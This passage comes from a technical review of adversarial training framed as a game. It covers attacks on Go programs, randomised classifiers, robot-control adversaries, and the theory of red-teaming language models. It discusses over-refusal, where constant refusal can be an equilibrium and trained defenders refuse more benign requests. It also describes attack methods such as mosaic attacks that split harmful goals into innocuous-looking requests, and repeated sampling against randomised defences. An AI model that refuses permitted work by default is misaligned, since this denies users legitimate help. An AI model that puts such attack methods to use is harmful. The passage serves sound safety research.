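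A new attacker trained against the patched program found a weakness that was much harder to fix. It lured KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounded and captured it. KataGo often predicted a win with over 99 per cent confidence until just before the capture. The cyclic attack, named after the ring, won 97 per cent of games against unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits, where it plays well above superhuman strength. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the attack still won 72 per cent of 50 games. A human expert learned the attack from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in over 90 per cent of games.

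The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it plays badly and loses to amateurs. Wang and colleagues see this cycle, which includes players at the very top of the game, as evidence against the idea that play among highly capable programs is mostly transitive. The cycle does not contradict Czarnecki and colleagues' theorem, which compares whole clusters. But their samples came from search programs of general strength, so they are unlikely to include a player trained to exploit one opponent, and the Go sample used a 3 × 3 board.

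In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08 per cent of self-play games from positions typical of the cyclic attack. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games, even when KataGo used only 32 visits per move. After further training against the new versions, the attacker won 47 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

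In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether more of this training would be enough. They attacked later versions of KataGo, which had trained on cyclic positions for a year or more. One new attacker used another kind of ring. A second exploited an unrelated flaw, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not legally recapture. KataGo's developers added both attacks to the training data, and the attackers' win rates fell from 65 to 3 per cent and from 91 to zero. Tseng and colleagues then adapted an older attacker to the improved program, using less than 1 per cent of the compute that had gone into KataGo. The adapted attacker won 75 per cent of games at 4,096 visits.

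Their own defence trained a defender and an attacker in turn over nine rounds, starting from the 2022 version of KataGo and the original cyclic attacker. In each round, the defender trained until its win rate against the newest attacker levelled off, and then the attacker trained against the new defender. The defender played 18 per cent of its games against the frozen attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength.

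This is nominally iterated best response, but in practice the defender trained against the newest attacker while also replaying attack games from every earlier round, because its training data happened to be large enough to retain them all.

Training did not cycle. The final defender beat all nine attackers it had trained against, and attackers generally beat all the earlier defenders too, even though the attackers' own old games had dropped out of the training data. Wallace and colleagues had found a similar pattern when they tested saved language-model attackers and defenders against each other.

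The defender was still not robust. The table shows win rates for attackers trained after each defence, with their training compute as a percentage of the defender's. The attackers always used 600 visits.

| Defender | Attacker | Attacker's compute (%) | Wins at 512 visits (%) | Wins at 4,096 (%) | Wins at 65,536 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original cyclic attack | 10 | – | 97 | – |
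| KataGo, May 2023 | Adapted cyclic attack | 13 | – | 47 | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 6 | 91 | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic, new ring | 13 | – | 65 | 27 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 9 | – | 75 | 56 |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 26 | – | 59 | 42 |
| After nine rounds | New attacker, from an early checkpoint | 5 | 81 | 4 | – |
| After nine rounds | New attacker, from the original cyclic attack | 9 | 91 | 5 | – |

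The last two attackers did not train against the defenders from earlier rounds. They did well when the defender used 512 visits, which is still enough for superhuman play, but almost always lost when it used 4,096, so the nine rounds gave some protection. The ninth-round attacker, which had trained alongside the defender, remained effective even when the defender used a very large amount of search.

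All three attackers of the final defender used cyclic attacks that differed in the shape of the ring or the stones inside it. A person who knows how to stop one can stop them all by capturing the stones inside the ring in time. The defender had learned to handle particular rings but did not generalize well to new ones.

A different meta-solver could not have fixed this at the end of the run, because the final defender already beat all nine stored attackers and would not have learned much more from reweighting them. Different weights earlier in the run might have led to different attackers, but the main problem was a shortage of new attacks. Finding them took 5,114 GPU-days over the nine rounds, 18 times as many as training the defender. Even so, the attackers in rounds five, six and eight did poorly against their defenders, probably because these attackers got stuck refining a weak attack.

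Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, and that a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. They suggest building this collection with attack algorithms that need less compute. They also list PSRO, which they did not test, among methods that might find and remove the program's flaws automatically. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) addresses the compute problem with MADRID, which searches for varied situations where a policy makes mistakes and does not require training an attacker. But finding such a situation is only part of an attack, because a real opponent also has to bring it about.

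Another possible remedy was to change the type of network. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might miss a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, but an adapted cyclic attacker still beat it in 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports a better result for a network that combines both designs. The cyclic attack's success rate fell from 70.44 to 23.91 per cent. However, that figure is for an existing attacker, and KataGo's developers had reduced existing attackers' success rate to almost nothing before new training raised it again.

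*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) shows that comparing defences against a fixed attacker can be misleading in control tasks. It reports tests of 432 attackers, each trained with different settings, against six defences. The strongest 5 per cent of attackers against one defence overlapped little with the strongest 5 per cent against another, so a fair comparison requires tuning the attacker separately for each defence.

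## Mixed equilibria in adversarial training of classifiers and control policies

Much of the theory of adversarial training concerns image classifiers, programs that assign each picture to a class such as "cat" or "lorry". The attacker changes the pixels slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that the classifier gives the wrong answer. Standard adversarial training looks for classifier weights *θ* that solve

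min over *θ* of E[max over *δ* of ℓ(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*)].

Here *x* is a picture, *y* is its correct class and *δ* is the perturbation the attacker adds to the picture, which must stay within a size limit. The loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and E averages over pictures. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes this two-player zero-sum game as the starting point for many algorithms.

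Because the maximum is inside the minimum, the attacker moves last, choosing a perturbation for each image after seeing the finished classifier. Adversarial training approximates this by searching for perturbations that fool the current classifier and updating the classifier to label the perturbed images correctly. The method doesn't keep a population or compute an equilibrium.

The main theorems on whether a defender should mix several classifiers date from 2020 to 2023. Work from 2025 refined them, mostly by showing that the answer depends on the number of classes and on which classifiers the defender can train.

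### When a single classifier has no equilibrium

In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020), Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues studied a binary classification game in which neither side randomises. The defender can use any classifier defined by the sign of a continuous function. The attacker can move each input a short distance but is penalised, either for every input moved or for the average distance. They proved that this game has no pure equilibrium if the penalty's weight *λ* is strictly between 0 and 1.

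A penalised attacker moves only the inputs close enough to the classifier's boundary to cross it. This leaves a strip beside the boundary without its original inputs, so the defender does better by relabelling the strip. Relabelling moves the boundary, and the old attack is no longer the best one. Without a penalty, there can be a trivial equilibrium in which the attacker pushes every input towards the boundary, whether or not it helps, and the defender has no better boundary.

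A further theorem shows how the defender can improve on any single classifier *h*₁ by mixing it with *h*₂, the best response to the best attack on *h*₁. If the defender uses *h*₁ with a probability *α* strictly between max(*λ*, 1 − *λ*) and 1, and *h*₂ the rest of the time, the worst case is strictly better than with *h*₁ alone. This holds for the penalty on inputs moved, and a similar result holds for the penalty on distance. The construction resembles a round of double oracle. The theorem does not give the size of the improvement.

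In Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, both sides can randomise and the attacker pays no penalty. Let *μ* be the defender's probability distribution over classifiers, *Q* the distribution of inputs after the attack, and *R*(*μ*, *Q*) the resulting error rate. The theorem states that

inf over *μ* of (max over *Q* of *R*(*μ*, *Q*)) = max over *Q* of (inf over *μ* of *R*(*μ*, *Q*)).

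The difference between the two sides is the duality gap, which measures the advantage of moving last. It is zero here, as in von Neumann's theorem for finite games, provided the loss is bounded, non-negative, and satisfies a mild continuity condition on the inputs. The ordinary error count meets the continuity condition for neural networks with continuous activation functions.

The equation guarantees an approximate equilibrium for any positive tolerance. An exact equilibrium exists if the defender has finitely many classifiers, or if the set of classifiers is compact and the loss satisfies a second continuity condition. The ordinary error count generally fails that condition because it jumps when a small change in the weights moves the decision boundary past an input.

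### A coin flip between two classifiers

Meunier and colleagues illustrate the gap with inputs on a line. Half of the inputs are at 0 and belong to the class "minus". The other half are split equally between −1 and +1 and belong to "plus". The attacker can shift any input by up to 1. Classifier L assigns "plus" only to inputs left of −½, and classifier R only to inputs right of +½. The table gives the percentage of errors under the best attack.

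| Inputs | Share of all inputs | L alone | R alone | Coin flip between L and R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 0 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| At −1 | 25 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| At +1 | 25 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| All | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 |

The coin flip halves the worst-case error on the inputs at 0. Shifting one of these inputs to the left fools only L and shifting it to the right fools only R, so the attacker has to guess which classifier the coin flip will select. The coin flip doesn't help with the outer inputs, because shifting them to 0 fools both classifiers.

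If the attacker committed to shifting all the central inputs to the right, the defender would switch to L and the error rate would fall to 50 per cent. An attacker that moves first therefore has to randomise too. With only L and R available, the two coin flips form an equilibrium with a value of 75 per cent.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when a mixture of two classifiers helps. Let *η*₁ and *η*₂ be the classifiers' error rates under attack. Let *p* be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either classifier but has no single perturbation that fools both. If *p* is greater than the difference between *η*₁ and *η*₂, a fair coin is the unique best mixture, and its error rate is

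½(*η*₁ + *η*₂ − *p*).

Otherwise the defender can do no better than to use the more robust classifier alone. An uneven coin is never the only best choice.

Suppose two classifiers fail on the same 40 per cent of inputs under attack. If no single perturbation fools both on any of these inputs, choosing between the classifiers with a fair coin flip lowers the error rate to 20 per cent. If this is true for only 10 per cent of all inputs, the error rate is 35 per cent, and if one perturbation always fools both, it stays at 40 per cent. With *M* equally robust classifiers, mixing can divide the error rate by at most *M*.

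The main objection to randomised classifiers is that *p* is usually small. Perturbations tend to transfer, so one designed to fool a particular network often fools others. Dbouk and Shanbhag point out that this makes it very difficult in practice to get *p* close to the error rates.

### What the experiments found

Pinot and colleagues reported that their mixture correctly classified 55 per cent of images under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, compared with 42 per cent for ordinary adversarial training. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, then developed a stronger attack and found that such ensembles were more vulnerable than a single adversarially trained network.

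Meunier and colleagues found smaller gains. They trained up to four networks in turn on perturbations designed to fool the current mixture, and adjusted the mixture's weights as they went. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was just over one percentage point higher than with one adversarially trained network. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four.

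The method also needs an attack oracle, and finding the best attack on a mixture is generally NP-hard. If the oracle's errors are at most *δ*, the best mixture of *L* fixed classifiers found in *T* steps is within 2*δ* + 2√(*L*/*T*) of the optimum. More steps reduce only the second term. As in double oracle, the guarantee is useful only if we know how close the oracle's attacks are to optimal.

Dbouk and Shanbhag's 2023 paper introduced a training method, BARRE, based on their theorem. It trains each new network on attacks against the whole mixture, including the new network itself. They compared it with a simpler approach, which adversarially trains several networks from different random starting weights and picks one at random for each picture. These are the percentages of CIFAR-10 pictures classified correctly under attack:

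| Network type | Networks in the mixture | One network | Independently trained mixture | BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 5 | 42.0 | 45.8 | 47.4 |
| MobileNetV1 | 5 | 46.2 | 49.6 | 49.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 4 | 48.7 | 51.4 | 52.1 |

Between 70 and 91 per cent of the improvement came from just having several independently trained networks. In theory, five equally robust ResNet-20 networks could reduce the error rate from 58 per cent to under 12 per cent, but BARRE reduced it only to about 53 per cent.

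Randomising saved computation more than it added robustness. A non-random ensemble that averages the outputs of four ResNet-18 networks also scored about 52.1 per cent, but it runs all four networks on every image, while BARRE runs one. A better attack than the one used to measure these figures could lower them all.

### Whether one classifier can match the mixture

*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) extends the two-classifier analysis to mixtures of any size. For each input, the matching penny gap is the total probability of the classifiers that the attacker can fool individually, minus the largest total probability of classifiers that it can fool with a single perturbation. The name comes from a game in which one player has to guess the other's choice. Under attack, the mixture's error rate is the average error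 rate of its members minus the average gap.

In the example on the line, the gap is ½ for the central inputs and zero for the others, which averages to ¼. L and R each have an error rate of 1, so the mixture's error rate is ¾, as in the table. In general, a mixture has a lower error rate than every classifier available to the defender exactly when its average gap exceeds the difference between its members' average error rate and the lowest error rate among those classifiers.

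They also proved that, with only two classes, the defender can replace any randomised classifier with a deterministic one that does at least as well under attack. The replacement outputs "plus" wherever the mixture's probability of "plus" exceeds a suitable threshold. In the example, that probability is ½ on the outer parts of the line and zero in the middle, so with a threshold of ½ the replacement always outputs "minus". Its error rate under attack is 50 per cent, compared with 75 for the mixture, and no classifier can do better because the attacker can shift every input to 0. But a classifier that always gives the same output is of little use, and without an attack its error rate is 50 per cent, compared with 25 for the mixture.

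This does not contradict Pinot and colleagues' theorem, because their attacker incurs a penalty. Mixtures can still be useful in practice, because the deterministic replacement may lie outside the family of classifiers that the defender can train, as it does here if only L and R are available.

The argument for randomising is stronger with more than two classes. Suppose there are three equally common pictures, one each from classes A, B and C, and the attacker can turn any two of them into the same altered picture. This gives three altered pictures, one for each pair of classes. A deterministic classifier must give each altered picture a single label. To protect picture A, it must label both of the altered pictures that A can become as "A", which lets the attacker fool it on B and C. It therefore fails on at least two thirds of the pictures, whereas a classifier that picks between the two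 possible classes with equal probability fails half the time.

Much of the earlier theory covered only two classes. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) use graph theory to analyse the multiclass case and conclude that randomisation can play a crucial role there. The two-class theorem does not rule out a real advantage for mixtures on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, though the advantage in experiments has been small so far.

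In other recent work, the value of mixing varies. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) describes a game in which the attacker chooses whether to base its attack on a defended or an undefended model, and the defender chooses which of the two to use. On CIFAR-10, the defender lost nothing by openly committing to one model. On ImageNet, the equilibrium defender used the undefended model 21.5 per cent of the time, presumably because attacks designed for defended models worked less well on it. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) considers people who change their data to get a better decision from a classifier. It gives conditions under which the best randomised classifier beats the best deterministic one, but warns that regulation may restrict random decisions in some fields.

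Small games like the one with two models leave out most possible attacks and defences. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) had earlier used a longer list of leading attacks and defences and solved the resulting table by linear programming. In double-oracle terms, this solves a restricted game without using the oracles to add new attacks or defences.

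All of these results also measure average success on a single attempt. If the defender randomises independently each time, an attack that works half the time succeeds at least once in three attempts with probability 87.5 per cent. Randomising therefore protects much less against an attacker who can try again.

### One adversary or several in robot control

A control policy decides how a robot moves from moment to moment. To make a policy robust, researchers can train an adversary that disturbs the robot, for example by applying forces to its joints. Most early work used a single adversary, but Vinitsky, Du and colleagues argued in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) that a policy easily overfits to just one.

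In their example, a robot tries to walk east while the adversary controls a wind from the north or the south. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean into it and may fall over when the wind stops or changes direction. Adding random noise to the adversary's force at each step does not solve the problem, because large noise tends to cancel out over time and small noise is easy to counteract. The robot needs to practise against a strong, steady wind whose direction it does not know in advance. That requires a mixed strategy in which the adversary picks a direction at random at the start and keeps it.

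Vinitsky and colleagues trained one policy against several adversaries that started from different random weights and learned alongside it. They chose one adversary uniformly at random for each episode. The method does not compute an equilibrium or store old adversaries. They tested it on three simulated robots, keeping the total amount of training experience the same regardless of the number of adversaries.

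To check for overfitting, they tested policies against adversaries from other training runs, much as Lanctot and colleagues had done in laser tag. A policy trained against one adversary did well against it but very badly against those from other runs. Policies trained against three adversaries held up against adversaries from other runs.

They then changed the friction on different parts of the robots' bodies, which the adversaries could not do. The table gives the average reward over eight such tests. Domain randomisation, an alternative method, trains a policy under many randomly chosen physical conditions, here different masses and levels of friction.

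| Robot | No adversary | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Going from one adversary to three raised the reward by 75 per cent for Hopper, but by only 7 per cent for Half-Cheetah and 2 per cent for Ant. In tests with up to eleven adversaries on Hopper, the reward peaked at three and then generally declined. The researchers suspected that each adversary was getting too little training, since a larger population shared the same number of episodes.

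These experiments are good evidence that a single learned adversary can be a poor training opponent, but they don't show that mixed equilibria explain the improvement. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest another explanation, that a larger population may simply be more likely to contain one strong adversary. They also wonder whether the benefit would disappear if a single adversary had its own source of randomness, which would let it play a mixed strategy.

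### Policy-space response oracles for robust control

The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) lists equal weights, priority weights and weights from double oracle or PSRO as ways to choose among a population of adversaries. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) uses PSRO because it can run on top of existing reinforcement-learning software.

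*Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed test. Earlier methods usually let the adversary choose any disturbance within a fixed limit at each step, so a strong wind could reverse direction from one moment to the next. Training against such unrealistic disturbances can make a policy too cautious. Liang and colleagues also limited how much the disturbance could change between steps, usually to a fifth of the limit on its size. The resulting disturbances are steadier and often harder to withstand.

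GRAD is PSRO with control policies on one side and adversaries on the other. It provably converges to an approximate equilibrium when episodes have a fixed maximum length and the number of possible actions is finite. The proof does not cover the experiments, because the simulated robots have continuous controls.

The researchers trained new adversaries from scratch against each finished policy to evaluate it. They repeated the training ten times and reported the run with median robustness. When the adversary applied steady disturbances to what the robot sensed, GRAD's average reward was 45 per cent higher than the best competing method's. When the adversary disturbed the actions of Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot, GRAD's lead was 17 per cent for ordinary disturbances and 40 per cent for steady ones.

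The sensing result is more informative than the action result because one of the competing methods had also trained against steady disturbances, by alternately training a policy and an adversary. GRAD's training against that type of attack is therefore unlikely to explain its whole lead. In the action tests, the competitors came from earlier work that did not cover steady disturbances. Neither comparison includes a population with equal weights, so they cannot show whether calculating the equilibrium contributed anything beyond the variety of opponents.

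Work from 2025 and 2026 gives reasons for caution about both studies. Rudolph and colleagues' results suggest that well-tuned policy gradients might have matched GRAD, although none of their games involved robot control. The 2026 tests with 432 attackers suggest that using the same settings to train a new adversary against each policy can favour the policies those settings happen to suit.

### Double oracle for generative adversarial networks

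A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator that produces artificial images and a discriminator that tries to tell them from real ones. Training the two in turn can be unstable, and the generator may produce only a few kinds of image. *DO-GAN* (Aung, Wang and colleagues, 2021) applies double oracle, with trained generators and discriminators as the two sides' strategies. To save memory, the method drops the least-used networks when either list grows beyond ten. With a limit of five, training did not converge. In a test with eight clusters of points, an ordinary GAN reproduced six and DO-GAN all eight. A standard measure of the distance between real and generated images fell on CIFAR-10 from 71.4 to 31.4 for a basic GAN and from 24.8 to 16.6 for a stronger design. On pictures of faces, it fell only from 7.0 to 6.3 for the stronger design. *Double Oracle Neural Architecture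 Search for Game Theoretic Deep Learning Models* (2024) later extended the approach. Better images are only indirect evidence that the networks are closer to an equilibrium, because image quality does not measure exploitability.

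## Red-teaming a language model as a game, and what an equilibrium would guarantee

In the checkpoint game, the police had to randomise because they committed to a plan before the attacker moved. A language model moves second, because it receives the attack before it answers. In theory, moving second allows a much stronger guarantee than a limit on the average attack success rate.

The simplest model of red-teaming has one move per side. The attacker writes a prompt *x*, the defender sees it and writes an answer *y*, and a judge gives the pair a score *r*(*x*, *y*) between −1 and 1. The defender tries to raise the average score and the attacker tries to lower it, so the game is zero-sum. The attacker's strategy is a probability distribution over prompts. The defender's strategy is a distribution over answers for each prompt, which is what a language model samples from when it responds.

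### The safety theorem

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, proved that the defender in a Nash equilibrium of this game answers every prompt safely. The theorem is the motivation for their method, Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both roles. It rests on three assumptions:

- An unsafe answer scores −1.
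- A safe answer scores at least 0, and more if it is helpful.
- The defender can refuse any prompt, and a refusal scores 0.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that the equilibrium defender answers some prompt *x*₀ unsafely. An attacker who always sends *x*₀ gives the defender a score of −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, or it would gain by switching to *x*₀, so the defender's equilibrium score is −1. But the defender could score 0 against any attacker by refusing everything, so the pair is not an equilibrium.

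In *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, a talk on the same work, Jaques (2025) contrasts this result with existing safety training, which does not guarantee that a model will withhold instructions for a bomb. Jaques expects each patch to push the attacker towards new attacks until it has covered the whole space of attacks. The theorem does not support this prediction about training. Liu and colleagues state in an appendix that they have characterised an equilibrium but have not shown that training converges to one.

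A guarantee about the training process needs different assumptions. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models a developer who finds and repairs attacks from a finite set of *N* over repeated rounds. It assumes that testing finds each unrepaired attack with probability at least *ε* per round, that every repair works and that no later update undoes it. The chance that any attack still works after *t* rounds is then at most *N*(1 − *ε*)ᵗ. This bound falls slowly when there are many attacks, because *ε* is then small. A team that finds 1,000 out of a million attacks per round starts with an *ε* of at most 0.1 per cent. With *ε* at 0.1 per cent, the bound takes about 18,400 rounds to fall to 1 per cent. If new attacks keep becoming possible, for instance because models accept longer prompts, the developer eventually repairs each one but may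 always have others left to repair.

### Unsafe answers that a Nash equilibrium allows

The proof assumes that the model's answer to *x*₀ is fixed. A model that samples its answers might respond to *x*₀ unsafely only some of the time, in which case sending *x*₀ no longer guarantees that the model's payoff is −1.

Suppose there are only two possible prompts. One is a request for bomb instructions, and no safe answer to it scores more than 0. The other is a question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. A clear warning scores 1, and instructions for making toxic gas score −1. The attacker always asks about the bomb and the defender always refuses, so the score is 0. If asked about cleaning products, this defender would give the warning 60 per cent of the time and the gas instructions 40 per cent, for an average score of 0.2.

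This is a Nash equilibrium. The attacker would only raise the defender's score by switching to the cleaning question, and the defender gains nothing by improving its answer to a question the attacker never asks. But anyone who does ask it has a 40 per cent chance of receiving the gas instructions.

In general, let *q* be the probability of an unsafe answer to a prompt and *s* the average score of the safe ones. When the value of the game is 0, as it is here, the equilibrium requires only that

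(1 − *q*)*s* − *q* ≥ 0, or *q* ≤ *s*/(1 + *s*).

With *s* = 1, the defender may answer unsafely up to half the time, but only on prompts that the attacker never sends. On any other prompt, the defender would gain by replacing its unsafe answers with refusals.

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap by using a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a stricter kind in which the defender must give a best response to every possible prompt, whether or not the attacker ever sends it. On any given prompt, the highest available score, *M*, is at least 0 because the defender can always refuse. If the defender sometimes gave an answer that scored less than *M*, its average score would also be less than *M*, and it could do better by always giving the best answer. Every answer it gives with positive probability must therefore score *M*, and so be safe. In the example, the defender must always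 give the warning.

The proof uses only the condition on the defender, so it holds whatever the attacker does and even if the game is not zero-sum. A defender that always gives the highest-scoring answer never gives one that scores below a refusal, which is true almost by definition. In practice, the attacker matters because it can find prompts on which the defender does not give the highest-scoring answer. But training directly corrects the defender only on prompts that come up. On all other prompts, which the stricter definition was meant to cover, safety depends on how well the model generalises.

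### Close to an equilibrium

No real model will reach an exact equilibrium, because ordinary sampling gives almost every string of words, including unsafe ones, some tiny probability. A useful guarantee therefore has to allow for small errors, and exploitability provides such a guarantee.

Let *d* be the exploitability of the current attacker and defender. In this game, it is the best score any defender could get against the current attacker, minus the current defender's average score on its worst prompt. A defender who always refuses gets 0, so the best score is at least 0. The current defender's average is then at least −*d* on every prompt. If the best safe score on a prompt is 0, its safe answers all score 0 and its unsafe ones −1, so the average is −*q*. Hence

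*q* ≤ *d*.

If exploitability is 0.02, the defender gives an unsafe answer at most 2 per cent of the time to any prompt that should be refused, including the worst one.

The bound is much weaker where helpful answers can offset unsafe ones. If safe answers score up to *s*, the same argument gives *q* ≤ (*s* + *d*)/(1 + *s*). An approximate version of the subgame-perfect condition avoids this weakness. If the defender's average score on every prompt is within *ε* of the best possible score *M*, then *q* ≤ *ε*/(1 + *M*), because each unsafe answer scores at least 1 + *M* below the best answer. The table shows the highest possible probability of an unsafe answer under each condition.

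| Best safe score on the prompt | Exploitability of 0.02 | Within 0.02 of the best score on every prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 51% | 1% |

Even a 2 per cent success rate may be too high, because an attacker who can send the same request 100 times, with an independently sampled answer each time, would succeed at least once with probability 87 per cent. A developer also cannot determine *d* from a training run. As with PSRO, a trained attacker gives only a lower bound on exploitability, and this guarantee requires an upper bound.

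### When the defender has to randomise

A defender that can choose its answer to each prompt separately does not need a mixed strategy. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) points out that the defender can give the highest-scoring answer every time, since some pure strategy is always a best response. The attacker gains nothing from knowing that answer in advance.

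In the table of three attacks and four defenders, the best mixture of specialists conceded 40 per cent and the generalist D4 conceded 35. This doesn't contradict the previous point, because each column of the table is a complete model with fixed strengths and weaknesses. A defender that could recognise each attack and respond to A1 as D1 does, to A2 as D2 does and to A3 as D3 does would concede only 10 per cent to each, so neither the mixture nor D4 would be needed. The table omits this defender because the example assumes that no training run can produce it.

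Mixing between models is therefore useful only when no single model can do well everywhere. There is good reason to expect this with real models, because all of a network's answers depend on the same weights, so training that fixes one answer can spoil another. The theorems don't account for this interference, and nobody knows how large it is for current models.

### Refusing everything

The safety theorem relies on the assumption that refusal is always available and never scores below 0, but this assumption also allows a useless defender. La Malfa and colleagues prove that constant refusal can be an equilibrium strategy. If the attacker sends only prompts on which no answer scores above 0, the defender cannot improve on refusal, and the attacker cannot push a refusing defender below 0.

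They also describe an "oracle" at the other extreme, which refuses only where it must and otherwise gives the most helpful safe answer. It is an equilibrium defender against the same kind of attacker. In the two-prompt example, where the attacker always asks about the bomb, three very different defenders all get a score of 0:

| Defender | Average score on the bomb request | Average score on the cleaning question | Nash equilibrium? | Subgame-perfect? |
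|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Sometimes gives the gas instructions | 0 | 0.2 | Yes | No |
| Oracle | 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

Subgame perfection rules out constant refusal here only because the judge gives credit for helpfulness. If every safe answer scored 0, refusing would be a best response to every prompt. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for multi-turn conversations. Its safety game gives the defender −1 if the conversation ends in harm and 0 otherwise. If constant refusal never causes harm, it achieves the best possible result against every attacker.

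Credit for helpfulness is not enough by itself. An attacker who is free to choose any prompt will avoid the ones that let the defender earn it. Liu and colleagues therefore give the attacker a seed request to rewrite, sometimes harmful and sometimes benign, and penalise it if the rewritten prompt no longer matches the seed in this respect. The defender loses points for refusing benign requests as well as for unsafe answers. Wen and colleagues use a similar scheme, with 1 point at stake for harmfulness and half a point for refusing correctly:

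| Request | Answer | Harmfulness | Refusal | Defender's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| Harmful | Safe answer without a refusal | +1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Harmful | Unsafe answer | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Benign | Safe answer without a refusal | +1 | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| Benign | Refusal | +1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Benign | Unsafe answer | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

If half the requests are harmful and half benign, a defender who refuses everything averages 1 point and an ideal defender averages 1.5, so constant refusal is no longer an equilibrium. The theorem in *MAGIC* requires every unsafe answer to have a negative total and every refusal a positive one, and these rewards meet that condition. They would not if correct refusal were worth 2 points, because refusing a benign request would then score −1 and answering it unsafely would score +1.

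### A hole in the constrained version of the theorem

The original proof covers a game without these extra rules. Liu and colleagues argue that its guarantee still holds "verbatim" if one treats some of the rules as constraints on the players. Under these constraints, the attacker must remain able to write benign prompts, and the defender must not refuse them.

This does not quite follow, because the last step of the proof has the defender switch to refusing everything, which the constraint forbids. The first step has the attacker send *x*₀ every time, which may also be forbidden if the attacker has to keep sending benign prompts. One can repair the argument by considering each seed separately and replacing constant refusal with a permitted defender that is always safe, but one must then show that such a defender exists.

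*Reflections and Fragments* gives conditions under which it does not. The paper studies mosaic attacks, in which the attacker splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocuous. The same request may be worth answering in one conversation but complete a harmful plan in another. A defender that sees only the latest prompt has to answer it with the same probability in both cases, so it can avoid contributing to the harmful plan only by also refusing the benign user. Showing the defender a longer window of recent prompts does not always solve this, because the request that distinguishes the two cases may have come before the window begins.

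The paper's remedy is a "watchman", a running record of all earlier information relevant to safety. Under explicit assumptions, a defender with a perfect watchman never fails and still gives useful answers. One assumption is that answering could never lead to harm in a conversation where a benign user needs an answer. Even with perfect memory, the defender cannot distinguish between two users with different intentions who send identical messages throughout.

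An imperfect detector weakens the guarantees of both safety and helpfulness. If it misses a dangerous moment with probability at most *δ* in each of *N* turns, the chance of failure is at most *Nδ*, or 10 per cent for a 1 per cent miss rate over ten turns. Its false alarms cause the defender to refuse benign requests. Instead of the equilibrium, the paper proposes choosing the defender that is most helpful to benign users in the worst case, from among those that never fail. The defenders trained in its experiments did not meet this standard. They resisted attacks better than the original models but often refused more benign requests, with refusals rising from 0.1 to 10.6 per cent in one case.

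### Giving up the zero-sum game

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object to making the game zero-sum. In their method, AdvGame, the defender should comply with benign requests and deflect harmful ones by offering safe information on a related subject. If the attacker's reward were the negative of the defender's, the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which neither complies nor deflects. Paulus and colleagues argue that this makes the attacker's task too easy and that the resulting defender would not be robust.

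They instead swap the two goals. The attacker earns a reward when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a benign one. It therefore has to make harmful requests look benign and benign requests look harmful, and gibberish earns it nothing. A separate check rejects prompts that change the meaning of the original request. Without it, the attacker could replace one benign question with another, and a good answer to the new question would look like a deflection of the old one.

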